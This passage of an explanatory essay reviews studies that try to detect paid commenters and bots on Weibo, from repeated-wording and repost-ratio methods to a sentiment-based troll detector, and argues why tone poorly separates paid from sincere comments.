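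The 95.2 per cent precision also depends on the mix of users, and suspects made up 37 per cent of the Sohu test. If they were 1 per cent of users and the detector made errors at the same rates, its precision would be about 26 per cent. That figure is rough, because the false alarm rate is based on only three wrongly flagged people.

Cheng Chen's work suggested another clue that does not depend on wording. PR firms share user IDs among their posters, so one ID may appear in two distant cities within minutes. The researchers looked for this on Sina but found too few cases to use it.

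### Reposting for a client on Weibo

In *Detection of Internet Water Army in Social Network*, Wang, Xiao and Xiao compared water army accounts with legitimate ones in Weibo data and trained classifiers on the differences. In *Dynamics of Trends and Attention in Chinese Social Media*, Yu, Asur and Huberman (2013) found a stronger behavioural signal than any of the four habits.

One study followed 811 topics on Weibo's trending list for 30 days in June and July 2011 and collected 574,382 posts, of which 65 per cent were reposts. Of the 40 accounts that had reposted most, 37 no longer existed when the researchers looked them up. The researchers used deletion by Weibo as a proxy for spamming, assuming that Weibo removes a single offending post but closes an account only for something like spamming.

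Then they divided each account's number of reposts by the number of different users it had reposted. An account that reposts 134 messages from one user scores 134, and one that reposts ten messages from ten users scores 1. Of the accounts that scored 30 or more, 88 per cent had disappeared, compared with 8 per cent of those that scored 1.

This signal may be so much clearer because the client is paying for the behavior that produces it. A hired commenter could slow down or reply to more people and still satisfy the client, but an account hired to push one singer's posts up the trending list has to repost that singer.

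Deletion is an imperfect standard, because Weibo's staff may have closed accounts for reposting repeatedly. If so, the ratio would predict their decisions without necessarily identifying paid accounts. But Yu and colleagues also inspected 100 surviving accounts with high ratios and judged that 95 were clearly spamming. The other five belonged to ordinary fans, who behave much like hired accounts when they repost their favourite stars.

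The study attributes 49 per cent of reposts to the deleted accounts, which made up 1.08 per cent of all users. That figure includes other people's reposts of messages the deleted accounts wrote, so sincere users probably made some of those reposts. The apparent clients were celebrities, talent-show contestants, companies and advertisers, so the study is evidence about the water army and not about state commenters.

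### A search for state commenters

Yang and colleagues looked for repeated wording among state commenters, reasoning that people who follow orders from a central office should write similar things. Their study is an early form of coordination detection, which finds groups of accounts that act alike more often than independent users would and needs no labelled examples.

The researchers collected the posts of 2,066 politically active celebrities from August 2012 to August 2013 and all the comments on them, then narrowed down the users in stages.

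| Stage | Users left |
|---|---|
| All 26 million posts and comments | 2.7 million |
| Users with at least ten messages | 470,000 |
| Members of the 155 largest groups with similar wording | 386,000 |
| After removing four groups that mostly posted links | 357,000 |
| Members of the 12 most political groups | 290 |

They compared wording with MinHash, a method for quickly finding near-copies in a large collection of texts. It cuts a message into every overlapping string of four characters, so a 20-character comment yields 17 strings. A fixed formula turns each string into a number, and the program keeps the seven smallest numbers as the message's fingerprint. The same string always gives the same number, so messages that share most of their strings tend to have similar fingerprints. The similarity score is the count of numbers that appear in both fingerprints, divided by the count of different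 numbers in the two combined. Two fingerprints that share six numbers have eight different numbers between them, so they score 6/8, or 0.75. Changing one character in the middle of the 20-character comment alters only four of its 17 strings, so a small edit usually has little effect on the fingerprint.

The researchers measured the similarity of two users as the average score over all pairs of their messages. They linked users whose similarity was above 0.2, and a clustering program grouped densely linked users.

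The next two stages filtered out likely spam and less political groups. The researchers first dropped any group in which more than half the messages contained a web link, a pattern typical of spam. A topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together, then sorted the remaining groups' vocabulary into 100 topics. Eight counted as political because at least two of three native speakers judged them so. These included the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim, and violence by city enforcement officers. The researchers kept the 12 groups that used the vocabulary of these eight topics most heavily.

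Yang and colleagues then read everything the 290 users had written. In five of the 12 groups, a single prolific user accounted for the high political score. The other seven contained 194 political users, of whom 112 were neutral towards the government, 75 supported it and 7 opposed it. The supporters were spread over several groups and showed no sign of acting together. The researchers concluded that state commenters either were not operating on Weibo at the time or were far fewer than people believed.

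### Why the search came back empty

The leaked Zhanggong archive is evidence against the first conclusion, although Yang and colleagues had no access to its accounts when they collected their data. Its emails begin in February 2013, so they overlap with about six months of the study, including the large burst of posts at Qingming. Zhanggong's commenters also posted more on Weibo than on any other commercial site.

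The second conclusion may well be right about coordinated groups under celebrities' posts, but the study provides little evidence about the total number of state commenters. King and colleagues found Zhanggong's accounts by their comments on the district government's own page. A county office that wanted to praise local roads had little reason to do so under a celebrity's post. The study also excluded anyone who had left fewer than ten messages in the sampled threads.

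The averaging could also hide people who were following orders. Suppose two commenters each left ten messages in the sample, *m* of each person's ten were copies of the same assigned text, and the rest had nothing in common. Of the 100 possible pairs, *m*² match, so the average similarity is *m*²/100. It passes 0.2 only if *m* is at least five, or half of each person's messages. Many of Zhanggong's commenters mixed assigned posts with personal ones and would probably have scored below 0.2.

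The program ignored short comments because it required at least seven fingerprint numbers per message. If it counted strings in Chinese characters, it excluded every message under ten characters, such as "I love China", which is four characters in Chinese.

The search for political vocabulary could have missed others. Yang and colleagues' example topics are mostly disputed issues, whereas most posts in the leaked archive were cheerleading, often about revolutionary martyrs. A group that thanked the martyrs in near-identical words might have been flagged for similarity but then excluded for lacking political vocabulary.

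Another possible explanation is that each commenter wrote original posts, leaving little repetition to find. The leak only partly supports this. People, not programs, wrote the leaked posts, but Quartz traced talking points that some of them had copied onto a local news forum, which a search of celebrities' Weibo pages would have missed.

The study most needed a set of known commenters to test its filters on. Without one, nobody can say what share of state commenters the method would catch, so finding none is compatible with almost any number of them. The leak named 498 Weibo accounts that could have been used for this. The paper mentions the leak, but it had appeared only in December 2014, shortly before the paper was published in 2015.

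The researchers had readers look for stealthier paid commenters, but they found only people who supported the government. The researchers reasonably concluded that support alone does not prove a commenter is paid, and that coordination is the only fair evidence. However, their search could detect coordination only when it produced repeated wording.

### Looking for automation

Bolsover and Howard (2018), in *Chinese computational propaganda*, looked for automated accounts instead of similar ones. They collected 1,543,165 comments by 815,776 users under the posts of 26 large accounts, mostly state media and government bodies such as *People's Daily* and the Ministry of Public Security. They chose posts from 26 January to 7 February 2017, around the Spring Festival, because King and colleagues had found more state posting at holidays.

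Only 145 users had left 100 or more comments. Bolsover and Howard examined when these users posted, what they wrote and which software they used, and found no sign of automation or fake accounts. They did find some trolling, and the most active user mainly attacked other commenters.

This null result is stronger than the one from the celebrity threads, because the researchers found plenty of automation on Twitter. Among the 100 accounts that posted most under hashtags about China, 71 sent all or nearly all of their messages through known automation services. None of the 100 promoted the Chinese government, and half posted against it.

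But the check covers only the most prolific users, which would exclude a person with a modest quota. Zhanggong's commentators averaged fewer than seven reported posts a month each, and even the Qingming burst of 2013 comes to about 60 per person. A salaried official could post that many comments entirely in these 26 accounts' threads without reaching 100. The study is good evidence that bots were not flooding official news threads in early 2017, which fits the leak, but it cannot show how many of the other 815,631 users had been instructed to comment.

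### What newer detectors use

Most recent work looks for social bots, accounts that software runs wholly or partly. *Social bot detection method based on fine-grained feature weighted expert network* (张, 高 and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from studying single accounts to studying groups, and from hand-picked features to deep learning. Many methods now use graph neural networks, which treat accounts as points joined by links, such as who follows whom, and classify each account partly by its neighbours. These networks can combine an account's behaviour, text and connections.

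Chinese researchers often test these methods on Twitter accounts. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Bot Detection by Variational Inference and Graph Neural Network*, call their target the "machine water army" and report an F1 score of 89.64 on TwiBot-20, a standard Twitter collection, up from 88.12 for the previous best method. More than half of the accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots, so a program that flagged every account would already score about 72. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Social bot detection framework fusing multi-scale wavelet enhancement and self-supervised learning*, search the sequence of an account's actions for regular rhythms and sudden bursts, using TwiBot-20 and two other Twitter collections. These results don't show how well the methods would work on Weibo.

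A more basic limitation is that paid posters need not be bots. The researcher Hong Li told a 2024 conference that water army members are often ordinary users earning some money on the side, and that algorithms do not necessarily find them, according to notes on snurb.info (2024).

Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, built a detector for Weibo. They paid about 300 people to label 100,000 randomly chosen accounts, with three people judging each account. The labellers had guidelines and examples but no strict definition of a bot, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained four classifiers on the 48,536 active accounts, using follower and post counts, verification status, membership level, names, profile descriptions and the text of posts. Together the classifiers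 were 85 per cent accurate, compared with about 63 per cent for labelling every account human.

Among active accounts that had spread a collection of true and false news posts, the detector classed 16 per cent as bots. The bots appeared more often among reposters than among commenters. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector probably misses some bots, and advise using its results only for a first screening.

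They also measured how similar each account's messages were to one another in meaning. The averages for bots and humans were 0.260 and 0.247 in one half of the data and 0.326 and 0.301 in the other. They read this as evidence that bots repeat themselves to sway opinion, but the gap is too small to identify an individual account. Similarity in meaning is not directly comparable with the 2011 count of shared words, and these accounts are not known to be paid. Still, the gap is much smaller than the one between suspected paid posters and other users on Sina.

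*Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* (2025) takes a similar approach to Weibo posts about the war between Russia and Ukraine, using twelve features of accounts and their behaviour. It trains a classifier on 161 bots identified by a detection tool and 178 verified genuine users. Verification status was by far the most important feature, with a weight of 0.401, followed by abnormal activity at 0.151.

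That ranking probably reflects how the researchers chose the examples. If the genuine users all had Weibo's verification badge and few of the bots did, the program could learn to treat the lack of a badge as a sign of a bot, even though most ordinary users don't have one. It classified 24,635 of 38,121 accounts (65 per cent) as bots. The two studies sampled different accounts, so some of the difference from the 16 per cent above may be real, but a fourfold gap is a good reason to distrust at least one of the detectors.

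*Linguistic Differences between AI and Human Comments in Weibo* (Li and Zhang, 2025) classified single comments rather than accounts. Its AI comments came from accounts that Weibo had publicly identified as AI, so the bots were not posing as people giving spontaneous opinions. The classifier used 34 features of style, such as length, punctuation and spelling errors, and scored an F1 of 91.8 per cent. It missed 5 per cent of the AI comments that users had prompted by mentioning the bot, but 12 per cent of the unprompted ones, which are closer to what a covert campaign would post.

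The test used roughly equal numbers of AI and human comments, but AI wrote only about one in ten of the comments the researchers originally collected. At that share, only about half of the comments the classifier flagged as AI would actually be AI-written. The AI accounts tended to reply faster than people, although some delayed their replies. Among stylistic features, the classifier gave the most weight to emotion, especially words expressing affection, happiness and surprise.

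## How does a sentiment-based troll detector work?

In the 2011 study by Chen and colleagues, repeated wording exposed most of the suspected paid posters. Weibo later began filtering out repeated comments, and the water army adapted. Jiang, Di Troia and Stamp (2021), in *Sentiment Analysis for Troll Detection on Weibo*, call these posters trolls and describe a newer kind of operation. Managers choose the targets, the timing and the overall emotional trend of the comments, but each poster writes their own. If the order is to praise an actress, a hundred comments may have no sentence in common, but all should be favourable. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a detector that combines a comment's tone with data about the account that posted it.

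They give no source for this description of the trade, although their argument for using tone depends on it. They add that clients mostly hired trolls to attack competitors before 2015, whereas celebrities and companies now mostly hire them for praise. The detector began as a master's project, and Jiang's *Sentiment Analysis for Troll Activity Detection on Sina Weibo* (2020) includes several details missing from the later paper.

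### From characters to a sentiment score

Suppose a fan comments 姐姐演技太棒了 ("Sister's acting is so great") under an actress's post. (This example is invented, but fans commonly address a star as "sister".) As in the 2011 study, the program first splits the comment into words. Jiang and colleagues do this with a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from a sequence of visible signs. Here the signs are the characters, and the states are each character's position in its word: beginning (B), middle (M), end (E), or single (S) if the character is a word by itself.

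The model learns from about 860,000 sentences that people had split into words. It counts how often each state follows another and how often each character occurs in each state, then picks the most probable sequence of states for a new sentence. The sample should come out as B E B E S S S, which gives the words *sister*, *acting*, *so*, *great* and a closing particle. Most of the training sentences came from newspapers and books, so the model probably splits internet slang less reliably. The program also discards very common words, which leaves *sister*, *acting* and *great*.

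A sentiment score is a number that a program gives a text for how positive or negative it is, in this case from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues calculate it with naive Bayes, a method that compares how likely the words would be in positive text and in negative text:

P(positive | words) = P(words | positive) × P(positive) / [P(words | positive) × P(positive) + P(words | negative) × P(negative)]

The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another, so it multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of the whole comment. The frequencies below are invented.

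| Word | Uses per 1,000 words of positive text | Uses per 1,000 words of negative text |
|---|---|---|
| sister | 2 | 1 |
| acting | 4 | 4 |
| great | 10 | 1 |

For positive text, the product is 0.002 × 0.004 × 0.010, or 80 in a billion, and for negative text it is 4 in a billion. Jiang and colleagues had 2.33 million positive Weibo sentences and 0.96 million negative ones, so P(positive) is about 0.7 and P(negative) about 0.3. The score is then 56 / (56 + 1.2), or 0.98. *Acting* is equally common in both kinds of text, so it doesn't affect the score. With these starting values, a comment containing only such words would score 0.7 rather than 0.5.

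The 3.3 million Weibo sentences were too many to sort by hand, and Jiang describes building that collection from a smaller one of about 35,000 sentences from shopping, film and book reviews. Apparently a program trained on the reviews sorted the Weibo sentences by tone, and the final program was then trained on the result. If the first program misclassified slang or sarcasm, the final program would have learned the same mistakes.

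Finally, Jiang and colleagues multiply the probability by a similarity score from Word2Vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. This step is hard to justify. If the similarity is never above 1, multiplying by it can only lower the score, so an unfamiliar but cheerful word makes a comment look more negative. Words used in similar contexts can also have opposite tones. Seah, Chieu and colleagues trained Word2Vec on posts from a Singapore forum and found that the closest word to "good" was "bad" (*Troll Detection by Domain-Adapting Sentiment Analysis*, 2015).

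### Six emotions that the detector never used

Jiang and colleagues also wanted to recognise particular emotions, so they hand-picked 500 Weibo posts for each of six: happiness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust and sadness. They then trained one hidden Markov model per emotion on three measures of how closely a word is tied to it. Mutual information and the chi-square statistic both reflect how far a word's use with an emotion departs from chance. The third, TF-IDF, is high for words that are frequent in posts expressing one emotion and rare in the others. A new comment gets the emotion whose model assigns it the highest probability, which for the sample comment would presumably be happiness.

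The six emotion scores are on a list of 19 candidate features, but not among the 13 that the researchers trained the detector on. The researchers say they dropped features that were not quantitative, but a score between 0 and 1 is quantitative. Jiang lists finding a use for the emotions as future work. The finished detector's only measure of sentiment is a single score from positive to negative, so it cannot tell an angry comment from a sad one.

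### Adding the account

The other features describe the account or the comment's place in the thread, such as the number of followers, the user's activity rank on Weibo and the number of likes. Raw counts vary enormously between users, so Jiang and colleagues also calculated two ratios, dividing the number of accounts a user follows and the number of original posts by the number of followers. They expected trolls to follow many accounts and post a lot without attracting followers.

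Suppose two accounts post the sample comment. The first follows 900 accounts, has 30 followers and has written 600 posts, so it follows 30 accounts and has written 20 posts for each follower. The second follows 200, has 100 followers and has written 300 posts, so its ratios are 2 and 3. Both comments score 0.98 for tone, so only the ratios make the first account look suspicious. But a teenager who joined last month to follow dozens of stars could easily have the same ratios as a troll.

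The main classifier is XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another, each focusing on the examples the earlier trees got wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained a support vector machine, the classifier type used in the 2011 study.

The researchers collected 31,980 comments from eight threads, mostly about celebrities and business owners, but labelled only four of the threads, which had 2,790 comments in total. These four concerned a chief executive's bankruptcy, an actress's volunteer teaching, a rumour about another actress's appearance, and celebrities' donations early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The largest thread, with 16,230 comments about a celebrity couple's matching sweatshirts, was not labelled, so it was not used in the test. The researchers also added 748 accounts from an outside collection, 75 of them trolls, bringing the labelled data to about 3,500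 entries.

### Which features the classifier used

| Features | Source of the sentiment score | XGBoost accuracy | Support vector machine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | Weibo sentences | about 80% | not reported |
| 11, after dropping the two weakest | Weibo sentences | about 82% | not reported |
| Tone and the two ratios | Weibo sentences | 83.64% | 87.27% |
| Those three, activity rank and position in the thread | Reviews | 89% | 81.82% |

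The three features in the third row are easy to misidentify because the 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues labels them only F9, F10 and F11, and its two numbered lists of features do not match. In the list printed beside the results, the codes stand for the number of likes, the position in the thread and the tone. In the earlier project, Jiang names the three features as the following-to-follower ratio, the ratio of original posts to followers, and the sentiment score. Jiang and colleagues evidently kept the old codes after changing one of the lists.

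The 89 per cent result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers added two features and replaced the Weibo sentences with the reviews at the same time. They had collected the Weibo sentences because reviews might not represent how people write on Weibo, yet the best result came from the reviews. The same change lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by more than five points, so there is little reason to think the reviews are better in general.

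XGBoost reports a weight for each feature, which normally counts how often its trees use that feature to split the data. In the five-feature version, posts per follower had a weight of 181, tone 110, accounts followed per follower 95, position in the thread 65 and activity rank 50. Tone therefore accounted for about a fifth of the splits. The weights do not show how much accuracy tone adds, and neither work gives a score for the same detector without it. Jiang cites an earlier Weibo detector that used only account data and reached about 90 per cent accuracy on different data.

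The difference between a comment's sentiment score and the original post's had a weight of zero. This feature was meant to show whether the comment clashed with the post. Within a thread, it subtracts the same number from every comment's score, which leaves the comments in the same order, and a decision tree uses only the order. The feature could add something only by comparing threads, and only four were labelled, so the zero does not prove that such clashes are uninformative.

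The features also don't match the stated reason for using tone. If managers set a common emotional trend, the evidence should be a group of accounts whose comments agree more closely than would be expected by chance. The detector instead classifies each comment separately. It can learn that favourable comments are more often paid in these threads, but it cannot detect that fifty of them expressed the same mood in the same hour.

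### How much the test can show

Jiang and colleagues report only accuracy, not precision, recall or the number of trolls in the labelled threads. In the outside collection, 673 of the 748 accounts were normal, so a program that labelled every account normal would be 90 per cent accurate. If the threads had a similar mix, even the best detector was no more accurate than that program.

The master's project also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is more informative than accuracy. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen troll a higher score than a randomly chosen normal user, so guessing gives 0.5. The support vector machine with 87.27 per cent accuracy had an area of only 0.67, so it would rank the normal user above the troll in about one pair in three. The version of XGBoost with 89 per cent accuracy had an area of 0.75. High accuracy with a modest area would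 be expected if most of the labelled users were normal.

The test may also have been much smaller than 3,500 entries. The precise scores, 81.82, 83.64 and 87.27 per cent, equal 45, 46 and 48 out of 55. Jiang and colleagues describe a five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the test set, and a fifth of 3,500 is about 700. Three scores from a test that large would be unlikely to all match whole numbers out of 55. Neither work states the size of the test, but Jiang refers to "a small number of sample data" in the conclusion. If the test had 55 entries, the scores of the two classifiers with three features differ by only two entries, and the true accuracy of the classifier that scored 87.27 per cent could be anywhere from about 76 to 94 per cent.

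The labels are a further problem. Jiang and colleagues decided who was a troll by examining the comments, as Chen and colleagues had, and by looking at each commenter's behaviour. To speed this up, they wrote a program that opened the users' Weibo pages one by one. Those pages show the follower and post counts used to calculate the ratios. Someone who expects trolls to have few followers will tend to label such accounts as trolls, and the ratios will then predict the labels.

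Even if the labels were perfect, the results would apply only to the water army. Jiang also concedes that fan groups in celebrity threads can bias the model.

Jiang and colleagues also built a Chrome extension that sends the comments on a Weibo page to the detector and blurs the ones it flags. Each false alarm would hide a sincere person's comment, and the published figures are not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

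### Earlier uses of tone

Jiang and colleagues say that their 89 per cent accuracy far exceeds the 78 per cent in the only earlier study they found that used sentiment to detect trolls, by Seah and colleagues in 2015. But the 78 per cent is an area under the ROC curve, not an accuracy. The comparable figures for the Weibo detector are lower, at 67 and 75 per cent. The data are so different that this doesn't show the 2015 method was better, but the figures don't support the claimed improvement.

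Seah and colleagues wanted to find people who sow discord on a Singapore forum, rather than paid posters. They read five threads for each of 40 users and labelled ten of the users as trolls. They trained a classifier on 20 users and tested it on the other 20, repeating this with 100 random splits. They gave the classifier only measures of tone, because with so few users it might otherwise have learned the topics that trolls discussed.

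Seah and colleagues first used a sentiment program that was trained on English film reviews. It lacked about 90 per cent of the vocabulary of the forum they studied, where users mix in words from Malay and Chinese dialects, and it rated "Aiyah, damn cham one", a lament, as positive. They then gave each unknown word the average sentiment of the sentences in which it occurred, which raised the troll detector's area under the ROC curve from 60 to 78. This is good evidence that a sentiment program has to suit the language of the site, but weaker evidence that sentiment reveals trolls, because the labelling instructions defined a troll message partly by its negative sentiment.

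Dickerson, Kagan and Subrahmanian (2014), in *Using sentiment to detect bots on Twitter*, used tone to find automated accounts. They analysed 7.7 million tweets by about 550,000 users around the 2014 Indian election. Adding sentiment features raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.65 to 0.73. Dickerson and colleagues call this a 53 per cent improvement, which is correct only when measured from 0.5, the score for random guessing.

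The features covered an account's whole record rather than a single comment. Humans switched between positive and negative much more often than bots, expressed stronger feelings, and disagreed more with the general mood. The bots' steady tone is closer to what the managers' instructions should produce, since someone with a standing order to praise a client has no reason to change tone. But a bot's consistency may come from its programming, and a person who posts for money can easily complain about unrelated topics between assignments.

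A team later adapted the method, called SentiBot, and won a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find bots that were trying to influence opinion about vaccination. The team found all 39 bots among more than 7,000 accounts with only one wrong guess, according to *Bot Research* (2022), a description by the team leader's own lab, the Northwestern Security & AI Lab. The team also grouped similar accounts, searched for anomalies and had people check the results, so tone alone does not explain its success.

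### Later detectors

Most later detectors use tone as one input among many. In *Emotional Bots*, Andriotis and Takasu combined sentiment with account data and other features of the text. Their detector scored an F1 of 0.95 on Twitter accounts that were not in its training data. Because that score is for all the inputs together, it does not show how much tone contributed.

Zeng, Li and Wang (2025) measured how much sentiment features improve bot detection in *Emoji-Driven Sentiment Analysis for Social Bot Detection with Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*. They calculated seven features for each Twitter account, including how widely its tone ranged, how much it fluctuated and how similar neighbouring tweets were. On TwiBot-20, accuracy was 86.39 per cent without these features, 86.64 per cent with the four simplest and 87.46 per cent with all seven. Tone therefore added about one percentage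 point to a detector that already used text, profiles and the follower network. Most of that gain came from the features that track an account's tone across many tweets, in line with the 2014 findings.

Zeng and colleagues argue that a bot cannot fake all of these patterns at once, because widening its emotional range would disturb its fluctuation or consistency. They did not test this on accounts trying to avoid detection.

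Other studies differ on whether bots have a distinctive tone. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (2023) found that the tone of bots and humans was "remarkably similar". *Echoes of Automation* (2025) compared the two in Brazilian political tweets, using a tool that scores how bot-like an account is. With a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.7, bots were calmer and steadier than humans. With a cut-off of 0.9, which kept only the most bot-like accounts, bots had sharper emotional spikes than humans. A detector that treated a flat tone as suspicious would therefore work on the broader set of bots but fail on the most bot-like accounts.

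Tang, Bai and Gan (2025), in *On sentiment recognition mechanism in Black Myth*, came closest to searching for a water army by its shared sentiment. They studied 7,604 YouTube comments about the Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong* and defined bot-like behaviour by three signs: very uniform sentiment, repeated activity across topics and formulaic comments. Two people coded 200 of the comments by hand and agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so readers can apply such definitions consistently. However, the researchers could not find out whether anyone had paid for the comments.

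## Why does sentiment fail to separate paid from sincere comments?

The argument for detecting paid comments by their tone has three premises:

1. Paid posters write in a shared tone, because a manager or an office tells them which tone to use.
2. Ordinary users seldom write in that tone.
3. A program can read the tone.

Jiang and colleagues relied on all three premises when they proposed picking out comments with extremely high or low sentiment scores. Each premise is partly true, but exceptions are common enough that a detector based on them fails even when people write every comment.

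### Supporters and fans share the tone

Premise 2 is the weakest because many volunteers praise the government and attack its critics on their own initiative. *A Different Kind of Army*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives figures of more than 20 million "network civilization volunteers" and 2 million employed internet commentators. If members of both groups posted equally often and in the same tone, only about one in eleven of their posts would come from an employee, and a program that recognised the tone perfectly could not identify which ones. Nobody knows how often members of either group post. Some volunteers may also be following instructions, which would make them state commenters too.

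People with no interest in politics can also sound like state commenters. The leaked posts that King and colleagues studied were mostly cheerleading, which anyone might write. A sincere tribute to a dead soldier at Qingming may match an assigned one word for word.

People who comment under an actress's post mostly like her, so praise from paid commenters, known as the water army, resembles what fans already write. Of the Weibo sentences that Jiang and colleagues collected to train their sentiment program, 71 per cent were positive. Suppose comments are positive at the same rate, 1 per cent of them are hired, and 90 per cent of the hired ones are positive. A positive comment then has about a 1.3 per cent chance of being hired, compared with 1 per cent for any comment. The share of positive comments is probably higher under a popular star's post, which would make praise even less informative.

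### The ordered tone changes with the event

Premise 1 may well hold within one campaign, but it fails across campaigns. If water army clients have mostly switched from attacks to praise, as Jiang and colleagues say, a detector trained on recent threads could miss a smear campaign.

State commenters vary at least as much. The comments that Gallagher and Miller attributed to them were often furious after the Hague ruling and mournful after the Tianjin explosions. If those attributions are right, a program that recognised cheerleading perfectly would have caught only 36 per cent of the state's comments on the ruling. After Tianjin, mood most clearly separated state commenters from the public, but a program with a single scale from positive to negative might have given the state's grief and the public's anger similar scores.

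Gallagher and Miller add that official manuals suggest the same employees write comments and compile the reports on public opinion that help revise plans for the next emergency. If so, the tone commenters are told to use changes in response to what the public has been saying.

Even in routine work, paid commenters don't use a single tone. About a fifth of the posts from the leaked Weibo accounts were factual reporting, which may express no emotion. Retraining the detector for each event would help, but researchers would first need comments from that event that they knew were paid. By the time they had those comments, they would have found much of the campaign without the detector.

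### Labels that repeat a popular belief

People who label a detector's training examples go by what they think paid comments sound like. The leaked record contradicts the common belief that state commenters mainly taunt and argue.

Specialists shared the belief, including King and colleagues, who say they held it before they studied the emails. They quote the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei, who described anyone opposing the United States and Japan online as a member of the 50 cent army. They also note that Han had to rely partly on intuition, such as whether a post seemed to "smell strongly of official propaganda".

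Readers can agree on which comments are paid and still be wrong. Wei's labellers agreed closely, yet the detector trained on their labels did much worse on the leaked posts. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out in a large collection, but a mistaken belief that all the labellers share does not, and more examples reinforce it. A detector trained on labels from readers who expect state commenters to argue will flag argumentative volunteers and miss the official who posts "I love China".

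The labels for the water army might be more accurate than those for civil servants, since a reader may find a hired promoter easier to recognise. But neither Chen and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues had a leak to check their labels against.

### How well programs read the tone

Premise 3 is the strongest of the three when people mean what they write. In *Limitations in cultural context* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues compared language models with native Chinese speakers on 200 words and 225 sentences. The models largely agreed with the speakers on whether the tone was positive or negative, and did better than a traditional word list. However, they exaggerated how strong the feeling was, especially in ironic sentences, which could mislead a detector that treats extreme scores as suspicious.

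Accuracy also depends on the text a program learned from. Jiang and colleagues took their review sentences from SnowNLP, a free program for analysing Chinese text. *Can social media promote vaccination?*, which used SnowNLP on 349,401 Weibo comments, cites studies that put its accuracy at identifying the emotions in such comments above 80 per cent. SnowNLP does less well at splitting Weibo text into words. In tests reported in *fastHan* (2020), it scored 79.65 out of 100, compared with 93.38 for the newer program that gives the paper its name. Training the newer program on Weibo text raised its score to 96.64, closing about half the gap to 100.

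A model that judges tone almost perfectly in reviews may be wrong about one Weibo post in five. *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (2019) tested a Chinese version of BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as sorting text. It was 95.3 per cent accurate on ChnSentiCorp, a standard collection of reviews. *Modeling the Interplay of Time, Space, Users, Topics, and Sentiment* reports 81 per cent for the same version on Weibo posts, even after training on thousands of them. The two tests are not equivalent, because the researchers converted the Weibo posts' original emotion labels to positive or negative.

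#### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is a more serious problem because it can make a critic look like a supporter. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Weibo user who replied to a discussion of Chengdu's lack of sunshine by quoting the city's promotional slogan, "the happiest city". A state commenter could have posted the same words without sarcasm.

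A sarcasm detector that considers the commenter's past behaviour as well as the comment was 91 per cent accurate, while five general language models, including GPT-4-Turbo, scored between 83 and 86 per cent. The most useful item in the commenter's record was how often they had been sarcastic before. Without it, the detector classified "This is truly genius" as sincere. The result may overstate the detector's accuracy, since half the test comments were sarcastic and programs had generated both the comments and the users' histories from a smaller real collection. Disposable accounts also have little history for the detector to use.

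Wang and colleagues list earlier hand-labelled collections in which 11 per cent of 8,702 Weibo posts and 3.6 per cent of 79,045 comments from the video site Bilibili were sarcastic. These samples may not be representative, but even the lower share is about six times the estimated share of state posts, 1 in 178. At the Bilibili rate, a program that mistook one in five sarcastic comments for praise would wrongly flag more comments than there are state posts.

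Newer language models still have trouble with irony. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 and two versions of DeepSeek v4, on labelling statements as toxic, discriminatory or suspected misinformation. They mislabelled 10.9 per cent of formal statements and 23.5 per cent of the same statements rewritten in *yinyang* style, in which the writer mocks a view by seeming to endorse it. Kimi-K3 was the exception, with an error rate of about 2.7 per cent in every style, but Zhou could not tell whether it understood the irony or gave nearly the same answer each time.

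Telling the other four models to judge the writer's real intention cut their errors on ironic statements from 28.8 to 19.2 per cent. They also made the opposite error, calling about 60 per cent of neutral *yinyang* texts harmful even when they could answer "benign". Zhou's task was not sentiment analysis, and the statements were written for the test, so these rates may not apply to a tone detector on Weibo. *Using LLMs to Infer Non-Binary COVID-19 Sentiments of Chinese Micro-bloggers* (2025) tested sentiment directly. A small model, Llama 3 8B, had an F1 score of 43 per cent for sarcasm, although few of the posts were sarcastic.

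People also struggle to identify irony. The majority vote of three outside raters matched the judgment of Zhou's team on only 18 of 34 sampled *yinyang* statements. When readers disagree this much, a program has no reliable labels to learn from, and using a larger model does not solve that problem.

#### Coded words and very short comments

Some writers hide a complaint inside a comment that looks harmless. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. The phrase in their title comes from *bu hao chi* ("not tasty"), which sounds like *bao chi* (literally "newspaper eat") when said quickly.

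Language models guessed each reviewer's star rating, and their error was measured as the average squared gap between the guess and the real rating. DeepSeek-V3.2's error was 0.47 on ordinary reviews and 0.80 on those with coded words, or typical misses of about 0.7 and 0.9 stars. GPT-5-mini's error rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Replacing the coded words with their meanings left DeepSeek's error at 0.82, so something else about these reviews was also hard for that model.

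Coded words probably cause fewer errors than sarcasm. Only 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews that the researchers checked by hand contained any. Coded words may be more common on Weibo, where users have censors and filters to evade, but the restaurant reviews are not evidence of that.

Very short comments are also hard to score because they contain so little text. Jiang and colleagues removed single-word comments, numbers and emoji they considered nonsense before calculating tone. That is sensible for training, but their sentiment program never learned from a kind of comment that hired posters can write with almost no effort. When a comment has only two or three words left, one of them can decide the score.

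### What the errors add up to

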